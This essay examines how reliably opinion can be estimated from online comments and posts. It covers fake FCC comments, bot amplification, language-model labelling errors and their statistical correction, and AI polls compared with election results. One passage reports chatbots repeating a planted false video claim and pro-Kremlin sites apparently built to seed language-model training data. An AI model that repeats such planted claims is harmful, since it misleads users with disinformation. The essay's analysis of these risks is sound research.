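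The New York Attorney General's office reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake (Arbel, 2021). A 19-year-old in California had filed over 7.7 million comments against repeal, and a group the office could not identify had filed over 1.6 million more. But Broadband for America had spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million fake comments in favour of repeal. Emprata had counted only 8.6 million comments in favour, so the industry's 69.9% consisted almost entirely of comments its own campaign had paid for.

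The comments for repeal had looked better than the others in Emprata's checks. 98% of them came with a complete address and email, compared with 70% of those against, and in a sample more of their addresses were valid. BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A "Secret Campaign"* reports that one contractor claimed its advertisements had persuaded 1.5 million people to put their names to comments, when it had copied about 1.4 million of the names and contact details from a stolen database. Checking that names and addresses are real can't detect comments submitted with stolen details. The Attorney General's office found no evidence that the broadband companies knew of the fraud.

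With fakes at about 82% of the total, the Horowitz and Manski bounds run from 0% to 100%, because 82% is larger than both the share against repeal and the share in favour. An analyst who knew only how many comments were fake would have learned nothing from the docket about genuine opinion. An analyst who also knew how many were fake on each side could subtract them from Emprata's totals. That leaves roughly 3.8 million comments against repeal and 0.1 million in favour, so more than 95% of the remainder were against. The 0.1 million figure is rough, since it is the small difference between two large counts that investigators made at different times.

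Another way to avoid the fakes is to count only comments that people appear to have written themselves. Emprata found 1.77 million unique comments against repeal and 24,000 in favour. In *Filtering Out the Bots*, Singel (2018) used about 800,000 comments that the data scientist Jeff Kao had separated from form letters and fraudulent campaigns, and reported that 99.7% opposed repeal. That percentage comes from a manual review of 1,000 comments, all but three of which opposed repeal (Cavanagh, 2018).

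For comparison, the Program for Public Consultation's *Overwhelming Bipartisan Majority Opposes Repealing Net Neutrality* (2017) surveyed a probability-based sample of 1,077 registered voters in the week before the FCC's vote and found that 83% opposed repeal.

| What the analyst counts | Against repeal | For repeal |
|---|---|---|
| All comments | 60.1% | 39.5% |
| Without disposable email addresses | 38% | 61% |
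| Also without foreign addresses | 29.5% | 69.9% |
| Without the fakes found on both sides | Over 95% | Under 5% |
| Unique comments only | 98.6% | 1.4% |
| Survey of registered voters | 83% | 16% |

Both attempts to remove fakes from only one side gave the wrong majority. Treating both sides alike gave the right majority but overstated its size. The remaining error comes largely from who chose to comment. If the survey is right, opponents of repeal were about 14 times as likely as supporters to send a unique comment. Some of that difference may also come from the unique-comment rule, which excludes every real person who signed a form letter.

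The survey is also an imperfect benchmark. Its respondents read a short briefing and arguments from both sides before they answered, so it measured what voters thought after hearing the arguments, and many had probably not thought much about net neutrality before. But a 67-point lead leaves a lot of room for error, and opinion was lopsided enough that any reasonable treatment of the comments would have identified the majority side. If opinion had been closely divided, the same comments could not have reliably shown which side was ahead.

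### A restaurant's new logo

On 19 August 2025 Cracker Barrel, an American restaurant chain, replaced the logo it had used since 1977, which showed a man leaning on a barrel, with plain text. Angry posts followed within hours, and many called the new design "woke". Fortune (2025) reported that President Trump urged the company to bring back the old logo because of the customer response, which he called "the ultimate Poll", and that the company had agreed by that evening.

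Some of that response was not from customers. PeakMetrics, a company that monitors online narratives, examined 52,000 posts on X from the first 24 hours and flagged 44.5% as likely automated. Among posts that called for a boycott, the share was 49%. Over the whole period to 5 September, which produced more than two million posts, it was 24%. An estimate from the first day would therefore have included a much larger share of likely automated posts than one from the whole period.

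These figures have the usual weaknesses of detectors. For example, PeakMetrics treats the identical wording of 70% of boycott posts as a clear sign of templated content, but real people also copy slogans. The figures are also shares of posts, and some accounts repeated the same message 10 to 20 times, so counting each account once would probably have given a lower figure.

The headline of Gizmodo's *Cracker Barrel Outrage Was Almost Certainly Driven by Bots, Researchers Say* goes further than PeakMetrics, which concluded that bots had inflated the scale of the dissatisfaction but had not started it. That conclusion is plausible. Suppose that 90% of the first day's posts were hostile to the new logo, and that the 44.5% of posts that were flagged were all inauthentic and hostile. Genuine hostility would still be (90 − 44.5) ÷ 55.5, or 82%. Even very heavy contamination was unlikely to reverse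 such a one-sided reaction.

YouGov surveyed 1,002 American adults online on 23 and 24 August, during the dispute. The posts matched the majority preference, as 76% preferred the old logo, but they were a poor guide to how much people cared. Only 38% viewed the change negatively, while 38% were neutral and 23% viewed it positively. The change made 29% say they were less likely to eat at Cracker Barrel, but only 6% ate there regularly in the first place. Neutral people rarely post about logos, so the anger looked more widespread than it was even before any bots posted.

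The survey came four days after the launch, when 65% of respondents had heard about the new logo. Some had presumably seen the online campaign or news coverage of it, so the survey cannot show what they would have thought if the bots had never posted.

### Effects that filtering can't undo

Inauthentic accounts can also change what real people post. According to Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann's theory of the spiral of silence, people who believe they are in the minority are less likely to speak. Their silence makes their view look rarer, so more people stop expressing it. *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* applies this theory to online communities. A lobby group could start the process by using fake accounts to make its opponents feel outnumbered.

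*To Tweet or Not to Tweet* (2020) describes an experiment on a Twitter debate about vaccines in which researchers secretly altered what participants saw so that most other people seemed to disagree with them. Afterward, 28.8% of the pro-vaccine participants and 15.6% of the anti-vaccine ones chose not to tweet their view. Some of them might have kept quiet anyway, so these figures are an upper limit on the effect of the manipulation.

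Suppose the city's invented residents discourage 15% of the 30,000 opponents who would otherwise have posted, leaving 25,500. Even if the analyst then deletes every inauthentic account and no genuine ones, 61.1% of the remaining posters support the charge, instead of 57.1%.

Other real people may copy the invented residents' arguments. Schroeder and colleagues argue that people revise their opinions to match what their peers seem to think more than in response to evidence. If a real resident comes to support the charge this way, public opinion has changed, and the analyst is right to count them as a supporter. The estimate is wrong only if the resident repeats the argument to fit in while still opposing the charge. There is little evidence on how often either happens, and Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter had no detectable effect on opinions.

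Planted material can also reach an estimate through the AI model that produces the estimate. In October 2026 a fake video accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating the false claim the next morning. Researchers connected the video to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group. The problem is worst in the first hours after a claim appears, when a search finds only the planted version because no reliable source has written about it yet.

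This matters for silicon samples and for any labelling model that searches the web, because deleting inauthentic accounts from the sample does not remove text the model has taken in elsewhere. PoSSUM's 2024 polls were partly protected, since GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023 and the model saw only the posts Cerina gave it. Planted content can also reach a model through its training data, though more slowly. Schroeder and colleagues point to the "Pravda" network of pro-Kremlin websites, which duplicate articles across hundreds of domains and have few human visitors. This suggests that the sites are meant mainly for the software that collects text for language models. However, the Talarico case involved a false claim of fact, and a model that repeats a planted accusation may still correctly estimate how many voters believe it.

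## How accurately do language models read opinions from posts?

After filtering, the council's analyst has 70,000 accounts, and 59.3% of them support the congestion charge. The analyst relies on a language model to label each account's stance and its owner's characteristics. If the model makes mistakes, it can put people on the wrong side or, by getting their age or income wrong, give them the wrong weight.

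Researchers usually check both kinds of label by comparing the model's labels with those of people who read the same posts. Much less often, they compare the model's labels with what the account's owner said in a survey. A model can agree closely with human readers but poorly with the survey answers, because human readers also misjudge strangers.

### Agreement with human readers

Models do very well on text written to make a political point. *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers* gave GPT-4 single Twitter messages by politicians from 11 countries and asked for the author's political affiliation. GPT-4 beat both experts and crowd workers in every country, and was right 93.4% of the time in the United States. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) used Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to place posts on a left–right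 scale. The model told left from right with 98% accuracy on one test set of paired statements, but with only 84.5% accuracy on statements from a Pew survey of Harris and Trump supporters, so accuracy can vary widely even on clearly written text. Residents' posts about the charge may be harder to classify, since a post may be only half a sentence under a photo of a traffic jam.

*The Infrastructure Divide* (2026), a study of what Reddit users think about new data centres, is closer to the council's problem. Two people with engineering backgrounds agreed on rules for labelling posts as favourable, neutral or against, then labelled 300 posts by hand to test several open models. The best model labelled the rest. Under one rule, a post that reports the rejection of a data centre counts as against. This is workable, but some people share such news because the rejection annoys them. The test measures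 how closely a model follows the two raters' rules, but not whether the labels match the Reddit users' opinions, because nobody asked the users.

For the 2020 election, Cerina and Duch hired 2,492 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small tasks, to judge the same accounts as GPT-3.5. The workers and the model agreed on 81% of the 3,537 accounts in the paper's table of 2020 votes. It was rare for one to label an account Democratic and the other Republican, but they often disagreed about who would not vote. The workers labeled 354 accounts as non-voters and the model labeled 366, but only 71 accounts got that label from both.

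Agreement was worse on personal characteristics. Cerina and Duch calculated how the labels for a sample of 1,000 accounts would change if the model replaced a second human rater. The model would put about 590 more people in the top income band, label 183 more as having a degree, and label 264 fewer as having voted Democrat in 2016. The model, the human raters or both must have badly misjudged incomes, but Cerina and Duch had no true answers to check against, so they couldn't tell which. Beforehand, they thought the model would probably do better than the human raters.

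### Agreement with the account's owner

Measuring a model's accuracy requires account owners who have answered the same questions themselves. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025), in *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, used 1,384 X accounts whose owners had volunteered their usernames in a 2018 survey. They gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, only the username or a link to the profile, and let them browse the web. They tested each model with three wordings of the question, and the table shows the lowest and highest accuracy across these six versions of the test.

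| Characteristic | Number of possible answers | GPT-4o | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 2 | 60% to 78% | 59% to 79% |
| Age | 4 | 58% to 83% | 69% to 90% |
| Social class | 3 | 76% to 90% | 18% to 65% |
| Politics | 3 | 34% to 59% | 22% to 42% |

The figures for age and class are less impressive than they look because the categories are so broad. "Adult" covers everyone from 25 to 64, and the median participant in the original sample was 33. "Middle class" combines three of the survey's five classes. A program that always answered "adult, middle class" might have scored about as well. Alizadeh and colleagues compare their results with random guessing, which is much easier to beat.

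The models were least accurate on politics, which matters most for estimating opinion. GPT-4o misclassified at least four in ten accounts, even though the survey's "somewhat liberal" and "somewhat conservative" respondents were counted as moderates, so the models only had to pick out strong partisans. It was significantly worse at recognising conservatives than liberals or moderates. Some of the mismatch may reflect real changes in people's views, since the account owners answered the survey in 2018 and the models assessed their accounts years later.

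Committed partisans are easier for language models to classify. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o on 3,511 Debate.org users who had declared themselves Republicans or Democrats. They used F1, a score that penalizes both missed cases and false ones. Guessing would score about 0.5 here, and a perfect classifier would score 1. The model scored 0.65 from a single argument. When it combined the arguments in which it was most confident, it scored 0.75 for political debates and 0.69 for other debates. Scores on Reddit were higher, at 0.83 and 0.80 respectively, but there the researchers inferred each user's party from which partisan community had upvoted them. Both samples were half Republican and half Democrat with nobody in between, so they were much simpler than a real electorate.

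For stance on particular issues, the best evidence is still a study by Joseph and colleagues, which compared human readers' judgments of tweets with survey answers. Where the two disagreed, the readers' judgments were consistently more liberal. A model that copied these readers perfectly would score 100% on the usual test of agreement with human labels, but its estimate of public opinion would have the same liberal bias.

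The readers also had trouble agreeing with each other. On lockdowns, neither reader was very confident about 61% of the tweets, and their agreement on those tweets was only 0.40, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Parents tweeted that they were exhausted by teaching their children at home, but many of them supported the lockdown. A congestion charge would draw similar posts from shopkeepers who complain about the cameras but want the traffic gone.

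GPT-4o and o3 are no longer among the best models. Current models probably misread fewer posts, so they should agree more often with careful human readers. But reading posts more accurately does much less to reduce the error from people whose posts don't match what they would tell a survey.

### Errors that do not average out

If the model mistook as many supporters for opponents as opponents for supporters, the total would come out right. In general it won't:

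labelled share = p × hit rate + (1 − p) × false-positive rate

Here p is the true share of supporters among the accounts. The hit rate is the fraction of supporters the model labels as supporters, and the false-positive rate is the fraction of opponents it labels as supporters.

Suppose a model correctly identifies 80% of supporters and mislabels 10% of opponents as supporters. In a collection of 41,500 supporters and 28,500 opponents, it finds 33,200 of the supporters and wrongly adds 2,850 opponents. The analyst therefore reports 36,050 supporters out of 70,000 accounts, or 51.5% instead of 59.3%. The estimate is nearly eight points too low even though the model classifies about 84% of the accounts correctly.

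With these rates, the errors cancel only when exactly a third of the accounts are supporters. A collection with no supporters would show 10% support, and one made up entirely of supporters would show 80%. A real rise of ten points would appear as a rise of seven.

#### Stereotypes

Lee and colleagues found that the models were more confident about texts with politically charged words, including cultural references such as Taylor Swift and Tesla. These cues help because they are right more often than not, but they are wrong about everyone who doesn't fit the pattern, and those errors make the estimates worse once the analyst weights the data.

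In a separate hypothetical collection, 40% of the accounts belong to cyclists and 60% to drivers. Support for the charge is 60% among the cyclists and 30% among the drivers, or 42% overall. A model that labels every cyclist a supporter and every driver an opponent gives an estimate of 40%. If only 20% of the city's adults cycle, weighting the accounts to match the city gives 36% support based on the owners' real views, but 20% based on the model's labels. Labeling by stereotype therefore causes an error of 2 percentage points before weighting and 16 points after it.

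#### Silence

Most accounts post nothing about any given issue. Joseph and colleagues had 15,160 valid Twitter usernames from survey respondents, and only about half of those accounts had ever tweeted. During a period that included a presidential election and a pandemic, 22% of the accounts tweeted about Trump and 9% about vaccines.

When users haven't posted about an issue, the model has to infer their stance from their other posts. *Predicting User Stances from Target-Agnostic Information using Large Language Models* (Loh, Wong and colleagues, 2024) found early evidence that this can work. For example, posts that never mention an issue may still reveal the author's moral values. But performance varied considerably with the issue, the method and the number of posts.

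Models also give answers based on almost no information. Alizadeh and colleagues set up 48 invented accounts, of which X suspended 21. The models still assigned sex, age, class and politics to the suspended accounts, although only a name and a picture were visible. Another model, Mistral, also gave answers, but when the researchers prompted it to explain one, the response was that it couldn't access Twitter accounts.

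Asking the model for a confidence score helps to spot such guesses. In Lee and colleagues' data, GPT-4o's least confident labels were about as good as chance, and its most confident ones scored above 0.8. But discarding the accounts with low-confidence labels skews the sample toward people who express themselves most bluntly.

#### Neutral answers and irony

If an analyst adds a "neutral" option, the model can use it for hard cases, and it may do so more often for one side than the other. Cerina and Duch saw something similar with GPT-3.5, which classified too many people as non-voters in 2016. Most of the extra non-voters came from the Democrats. Suppose the model labels 10% of the charge's supporters and 30% of its opponents neutral and classifies everyone else correctly. Support among the remaining accounts would then be 65.2%.

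Irony could produce that kind of imbalance. An opponent of the charge might use positive words ironically, as in "Wonderful, now I can pay to visit my own mother." A model that takes this post literally counts its author as a supporter, and one that labels it neutral also misses an opponent. If people mock the charge more often than they mock its critics, these errors undercount opponents more than supporters.

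#### Wording and refusals

Alizadeh and colleagues tested models on the same accounts with different prompts. o3 got social class right for 65% of accounts with one wording and 18% with another. GPT-4o got politics right for 59% of accounts when the prompt gave the username and 34% when it gave a link to the profile.

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how much the choice of model and prompt can change a study's conclusions. They redid 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models, producing 13 million labels, and tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos express more right-wing economic positions than another's. Even the best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time. By picking among the models and a handful of rephrased prompts, a researcher could have produced a false finding for 94.4%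 of the hypotheses where no real difference existed. Where there was a real difference, the choice of set-up could reverse its direction in 68.3% of cases. Prompt design explained under 1% of the variation in risk, so careful prompting generally did little to help. The risk is greatest for results near the threshold of statistical significance, which changes in the labels can push across. A council with a 51.5% estimate has much the same problem, because a small change in the labels could move the estimate below half.

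Whether a model refuses requests depends on its version. GPT-4o, o3 and Llama never refused a request in the study by Alizadeh and colleagues, but Cerina had to avoid newer versions of GPT-4o because of refusals. If a model refuses mainly on abusive posts, the estimate leaves out more people from whichever side posts more abuse.

### Correcting the labels by hand

An analyst can remove labelling error without knowing what caused it. The method is to draw some accounts at random, have people label them carefully, and measure how far the model is off:

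corrected share = mean of the model's labels on all accounts + mean of (human label − model label) on the hand-labelled accounts

A label is 1 for a supporter and 0 for an opponent. In a random sample of 1,000 of the city's accounts, the human readers should find about 593 supporters and the model about 515, a difference of 7.8 percentage points. Adding this to the model's 51.5% gives 59.3%.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, worked out the uncertainty of this estimator, which survey statisticians already knew as the difference estimator. For n hand-labelled accounts and N accounts with only a model label,

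95% margin = 1.96 × √(variance of (model − human) ÷ n + variance of the model's labels ÷ N)

The second term nearly vanishes when N is large, so the precision depends on how often the model and the readers disagree. For the city, the margin of error is 2.5 points, compared with 3.0 points from the 1,000 hand labels alone. Reaching 2.5 points with hand labels alone would take about 1,540 of them, so the 70,000 machine labels improve precision as much as roughly 540 more hand labels would. If the model were right about 95% of accounts on each side, the margin would fall to 1.4 points, the same as with about 4,500 hand labels.

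If the model is inaccurate enough, the margin of error is wider than it would be with hand labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by adding a weight, set automatically from the data, that ranges from ignoring the model to using it as fully as the formula above does. In the city, the best weight cuts the margin to about 2.2 points.

#### Choosing which accounts to check

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, propose a more general version called design-based supervised learning. It replaces each account's label with a corrected one:

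corrected label = g + (R ÷ π) × (Y − g)

Here g is the predicted label, Y is the human label, and R is 1 if people labelled the account and 0 if they didn't. π is the probability, set by the analyst, that the account is picked for hand-labelling. If the analyst draws 1,000 accounts out of 70,000 at random, π is 1/70, so each labelled account represents 70 accounts and any mistake found in it counts 70 times. Averaging the corrected labels then gives the same result as the simple formula. This method also lets π differ between accounts. For example, the analyst could check every account that seems to belong to someone over 75 and only a few of the younger people's accounts, since each of the older people's accounts carries a large weight.

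Egami and colleagues tested a method that uses a small set of hand labels to correct estimates based on a model's labels. They tried it on 17 existing datasets with flan-ul2, an open model that was strong for its time. On a dataset about misinformation, the model's labels were 77.6% accurate, the estimated share was 9 percentage points off, and the stated 95% range contained the true value in 0.6% of trials. Correcting the estimate with 100 hand labels removed the bias, and the range then contained the true value in 96.2% of trials. On a dataset about emotions, the labels were only 70.3% accurate, but the bias was 2 points because more of the mistakes cancelled out. The uncorrected estimate was typically a little closer to the truth than the corrected one, since the correction adds noise from the small sample. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to the error in a total, and an analyst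 can't know whether the mistakes cancel out without hand-labelling some of the data.

#### What the correction assumes

Every account must have a known, non-zero chance of selection for hand-labelling. Labels from 1,000 accounts that were easy to find don't meet this condition, and neither do last month's labels if this month's posts are about something else. The model must also be developed without using the accounts that test it. If the analyst rewrites the prompt until the model does well on the test accounts, the measured error will be too small. One part of Egami and colleagues' method learns from the hand labels. To avoid this problem there, they split the labels into groups and predict each group from the others.

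The human labels must also be right, and what counts as right depends on which of the two standards of accuracy applies. If people label posts by reading them, the correction recovers what careful readers would have concluded, including any bias like the one Joseph and colleagues found. Correcting towards what account owners actually think requires the owners' own answers. Only 14% of Joseph and colleagues' survey respondents supplied a username, and they chose to do so, so their chances of selection are unknown and the guarantee no longer holds. An analyst can fairly easily get either a random sample or the owners' answers, but rarely both.

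The method corrects the outcome, which here is stance. Egami and colleagues exclude cases where labels taken from text are explanatory variables, which is how MRP uses guessed age and income. So the correction can fix the estimated share in favour but still leave people in the wrong weighting groups.

Baumann and colleagues also found that corrections of this kind reduced false findings to the intended rate but raised the rate of missed real ones by up to 60 percentage points. Using 100 human labels alone prevented false findings better than using 100,000 labels from a model. The corrected estimate accounts for its uncertainty, which is often too large to tell two groups apart.

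### Back to 59.3%

In the city, the correction works as intended but makes the estimate worse, raising it from 51.5% to 59.3% when true support is 40%. The model had missed a fifth of the supporters, and this error happened to offset part of the surplus created by keen posters and invented residents.

Correction could easily have helped instead. A model with a hit rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 20% would have produced a figure of 61.5%, and correcting it would have improved the estimate. The analyst sees only the figure from the model's labels and can't tell whether correcting it would help or hurt.

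Leaving the model's labeling errors uncorrected because the errors might cancel also distorts any later correction. Suppose the analyst learns that supporters are twice as likely to post as opponents, and halves the odds of support to adjust for it. Starting from the corrected 59.3%, this gives 42.1%, which is still two points too high because of the invented residents. Starting from the uncorrected 51.5%, it gives 34.7%, which is too low because the model's mistakes had already removed part of the surplus of supporters.

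## How well have AI estimates matched votes and polls?

Elections are the best chance to catch errors that happen to cancel out, because estimates can be compared with official vote counts. Cerina tested PoSSUM this way in 2024 by publishing its estimates before the result was known.

The final poll ran from 17 to 26 October with 1,054 X users. Cerina turned it into an estimate for every state and gave Trump a 65% chance of winning. The estimates were right about the winner in 50 of 51 contests, counting the District of Columbia as a state, and wrong only in Nevada. They also ranked the states almost correctly from most Democratic to most Republican, with a rank correlation of 0.97, where 1 is a perfect ordering.

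The estimated size of each win was much less accurate. Cerina measured errors in the margin, the Republican share minus the Democratic share. The root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large misses, was 7.3 points, and on average the estimates were 2.6 points too favourable to Harris. Only 61% of the results fell inside the 90% ranges. Much of the error came from states that were never in doubt, because MRP's smoothing makes safe states look closer than they are.

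In the seven swing states, the estimates were typically off by about 3 points and leaned against Trump by 1.2 points. Only Arizona's result fell outside its 90% range. But the estimates ranked these states in the wrong order (their correlation with the results was negative), so they would not have helped a campaign choose where to spend its last week.

The estimates gave minor candidates far more support than they received in the election. Cerina pooled all five PoSSUM polls to get enough of their supporters, but still overestimated Robert F. Kennedy Jr. by 3.6 points and the independent Cornel West by 3 points. Trump won Wisconsin by less than a point, while the pooled polls put his lead there between 1 and 6.6 points. Cerina thinks the extra support for West came mostly from Harris's share.

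Cerina also compared PoSSUM with 464 state polls by 137 pollsters. Its typical error was about the same as the average pollster's. It was 3.3 points smaller than CNN's and 1.1 points smaller than YouGov's, but 1.4 points larger than Emerson's and 2.2 points larger than AtlasIntel's. Cerina argues that the comparison favours the other pollsters, since they choose which states to poll. However, he used each pollster's latest poll in a state since 25 July. Some of these may be months older than PoSSUM's, which gives PoSSUM an advantage.

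### What the 2020 map would have predicted

Only six states flipped between 2020 and 2024, all from Biden to Trump: Arizona, Georgia, Michigan, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. Copying the 2020 map would have predicted the right winner in 45 of 51 contests without any polls or social media posts.

A better rule, uniform swing, moves every state's last margin by the same number of points. Biden won the six states by between 0.2 points (Georgia) and 2.8 points (Michigan), and his next-closest win was Minnesota, by 7.1 points. Under this rule, any national shift towards Trump of between 2.8 and 7.1 points gives the right winner in every state. The actual shift was 5.9 points.

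PoSSUM's national estimate implied a shift of 2.5 points from 2020. Adding that shift to every state's 2020 margin also gives 50 correct winners, with Michigan wrong instead of Nevada. Using the 1.9-point shift implied by YouGov's national polls would have given 49. The table compares PoSSUM's own state estimates with these rules, using official state results to calculate the rules' errors.

| Method | Winners named correctly, out of 51 | Typical error on the margin | Typical error in swing states |
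|---|---|---|---|
| PoSSUM's state estimates | 50 | 7.3 points | About 3 points |
| 2020 result repeated | 45 | About 5 points | About 4 points |
| 2020 result plus PoSSUM's national shift | 50 | About 3 points | About 2 points |
| 2020 result plus the actual national shift | 51 | About 3 points | About 3 points |

Nobody could have used the last rule before the vote. The other two needed only information that Cerina had in October, and both estimated the margin more accurately than PoSSUM across all the states. PoSSUM's state estimates were more accurate than the 2020 results only in the swing states. They would have been even more accurate if Cerina had used the poll only for the national shift and taken everything else from 2020.

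The rank correlation of 0.97 is also less impressive than it looks. Republicans win around 5% of the vote in Washington, D.C. and around 70% in Wyoming, and differences that large hardly change from one election to the next. In their study of the 2020 election, Cerina and Duch found that uniform swing alone correlated at 0.99 with the state margins.

PoSSUM added an estimate of the national shift toward Trump, but that estimate was less than half the actual shift. Biden won the popular vote by about 4.5 points in 2020, so PoSSUM's estimated shift of 2.5 points put Harris about 2 points ahead nationwide. Trump won the popular vote by about 1.5 points. PoSSUM got the direction right, although its own calculation gave a 14% chance that the country had moved the other way. Any error in the national figure also affects all 51 state estimates, so the 2024 election was closer to one test of the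 method than to 51.

### The 2020 election in hindsight

Cerina and Duch compared their earlier method with uniform swing when they applied it to 2020. They also ran their model on several other kinds of data, which makes it easier to see where the error came from.

| Source of the data | Typical error on the margin | Results inside the 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| X accounts labelled by GPT-3.5, at least ten tweets each | 6 points | 65% |
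| X accounts labelled by GPT-3.5, at least five tweets each | 10 points | 14% |
| X accounts labelled by human workers | 11 points | 47% |
| The workers' own survey answers | 9 points | 84% |
| American National Election Studies | 3 points | 100% |
| FiveThirtyEight's forecast | 5 points | 88% |
| Uniform swing | 3 points | – |

In the published version, Cerina and Duch describe their estimates as on a par with FiveThirtyEight's and with models fitted to very expensive samples. The first comparison is fair, since the errors were close, at 6 and 5 points. The second is harder to accept, because the same model had half the error when it used the American National Election Studies. Uniform swing was as accurate as the model using that survey, but Cerina and Duch gave it the true national swing, which nobody knew until after the vote.

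In the second row, Cerina and Duch required only five tweets per account, which gave them about 29,000 accounts instead of about 4,500 but left the model less to read about each person. The larger sample had a bigger error, and its ranges were so narrow that they missed most of the results.

A fairer test of state estimates is whether they show which states moved more than others, since uniform swing assumes they all moved equally. The best set of X labels explained 22% of the variation between states in the Democratic swing and 42% in the Republican swing, compared with 62% and 61% for FiveThirtyEight's forecast. The tweets may not account for all of the 22% and 42%, because the model also used each state's share of white, evangelical and college-educated residents, an economic index, the president's approval rating and deaths from COVID-19.

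### Did the posts contribute anything?

State margins provide little new information because the 2020 results already explain most of them. Voter groups are more informative because they moved by very different amounts. Cerina compared PoSSUM's and YouGov's estimates of each group's movement since 2020 with the average of other polls.

| Group | Shift towards Trump, PoSSUM | Shift towards Trump, average of other polls | Shift towards Trump, YouGov |
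|---|---|---|---|
| Black voters | 8.7 points | 8.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Hispanic voters | 1.1 points | 18.9 points | 13.9 points |
| Aged 18 to 25 | 1.9 points | 21.4 points | 13.6 points |
| Aged 65 and over | 0.0 points | −3.0 points | 5.2 points |

PoSSUM was almost exactly right about Black voters, and Cerina credits this for its correct calls in Georgia and North Carolina. It missed nearly the whole shift among Hispanic voters, which is probably why it called Nevada wrong. The gap for young adults is partly an artefact, because few pollsters report separately on people aged 18 to 25, so the polling average includes older people.

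Across the 13 groups that Cerina lists, PoSSUM's estimated shifts differ from those in the polling average by a mean of 5.1 points. Assuming no group moved gives a mean gap of 7.8 points, and assuming every group moved by PoSSUM's national 2.5 points gives 6.4. If the other polls were right, this is modest evidence that PoSSUM had information about groups that the 2020 results did not contain.

The information may have come from GPT-4o's training data rather than the posts. That data ran to October 2023 and could have included news coverage of Trump's gains with Black voters. Cerina suspects that the training data also contributed to the error on minor candidates, who were polling well at that time. He also suggests that people who argue about politics on X may really be more drawn to such candidates, or that GPT-4o had too little information about a candidate with no electoral record. He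 can't test these ideas by rerunning the 2024 polls, because newer versions of the model may have been trained on the result.

PoSSUM's design could also hide real change. GPT-4o infers both a person's 2020 vote and their 2024 vote from their 2024 posts. Someone who voted for Biden and now posts in support of Trump could easily be labelled a Trump voter in both years. Suppose 100 voters split 50–50 in 2020, and three of Biden's voters then switch. If the model marks all 53 of Trump's current supporters as his past voters too, weighting the sample back to the 2020 result turns 53–47 into 50–50. This may partly explain why PoSSUM picked up less than half of the national shift.

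### Estimates made without any posts

Testing a language model without social media posts is one way to judge what the posts contribute. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election Season*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) asked a dozen model set-ups a fixed set of questions almost every day of the campaign. Many models refused to say who would win, so the researchers asked them to predict exit polls, which news organisations conduct as people leave polling stations, and inferred the predicted winner from the answers.

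The method calculates the vote shares implied by a model's other predictions. Suppose a model predicts that 46% of all voters will call the economy their main concern, as will 86% of Trump's voters and 6% of Harris's. The overall figure can be 46% only if the candidates have equal numbers of voters, because (46 − 6) ÷ (86 − 6) = 50%. These predictions therefore imply a tie, even though the model didn't forecast the election directly.

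Parikh and colleagues compared their nine set-ups' estimates of the candidates' popularity, based on the same data, with five national polls of 1,023 to 2,496 people each.

All nine models overestimated how favourably people viewed Harris. The median prediction was around 60% favourable, 10 to 15 points above the polls, and GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo put her well above 80% when the polls had her close to even. Errors on Trump were mostly 5 to 10 points, and their direction depended on which poll the researchers used as the benchmark. Parikh and colleagues suggest that the models were less accurate on Harris because they had a decade of coverage of Trump to learn from but much less about her.

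Giving the models internet access made their answers change more often, but they still leaned the same way. Many models without internet access repeated identical figures for days, and GPT-4o gave the same figure for Trump throughout. An estimate that doesn't change can't track a campaign, even if it happens to be close to the polls.

PoSSUM also used GPT-4o, but its estimate of the national margin was off by 3.3 points. Favourability and voting intention are different questions, so the two errors aren't directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that GPT-4o's general impression of the candidates was not enough to produce PoSSUM's result. The rest of its accuracy must have come from the posts, the quotas and the 2020 results, and Cerina's design can't separate their contributions. Running the same system without the posts in the prompt would have shown how much they mattered.

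#### Policy questions

Models do better on policy questions when asked for the whole distribution of answers. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, tested GPT-4o-mini on 84 questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study. They split the population into 20 groups by race, gender and ideology, giving 1,680 combinations of group and question.

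They asked the model in two ways. In one, it played a member of the group and picked an answer, 20 times for each combination. In the other, it estimated in a single reply what percentage of the group would choose each answer. The second method came closer to the group's real average in 73% of the combinations, and its error was smaller by an average of 10 percentage points of the response scale.

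The role-playing method failed mainly because the simulated people agreed far too much. Twenty imaginary conservatives tend to give the typical conservative answer, whereas real conservatives disagree among themselves. Asking for percentages avoids most of this problem and produced a spread of answers close to the real one.

A model is best tested on questions whose answers can't have been in its training data. The 2022 survey came out in March 2023, before GPT-4o-mini's training data ended, so Gong and colleagues can't rule out that the data included some of the results. *Inferring the Public Mind* addresses this by using recent Pew Research Center polls. GPT-4's error on four of them ranged from 4% to 9%, lower than that of the traditional methods in the comparison, and it represented Democratic views better than Republican ones. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 were about as accurate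 on three further surveys and showed less partisan skew.

An error of that size is good for an estimate that costs almost nothing. But if the council saw an estimate of 40% support for its congestion charge, it would still not know whether actual support was 31% or 49%. Models' training data also contains much less about the opinions of one city than about those of the United States.

AI systems can predict elections without reading anyone's social media posts, by combining published polls, past results and news. They have become good forecasters in general, and the best now do about as well as professionals in comparisons by Metaculus, a forecasting platform. An AI poll that names the right winner is therefore evidence that the posts helped only if it is more accurate than a forecast made without them.

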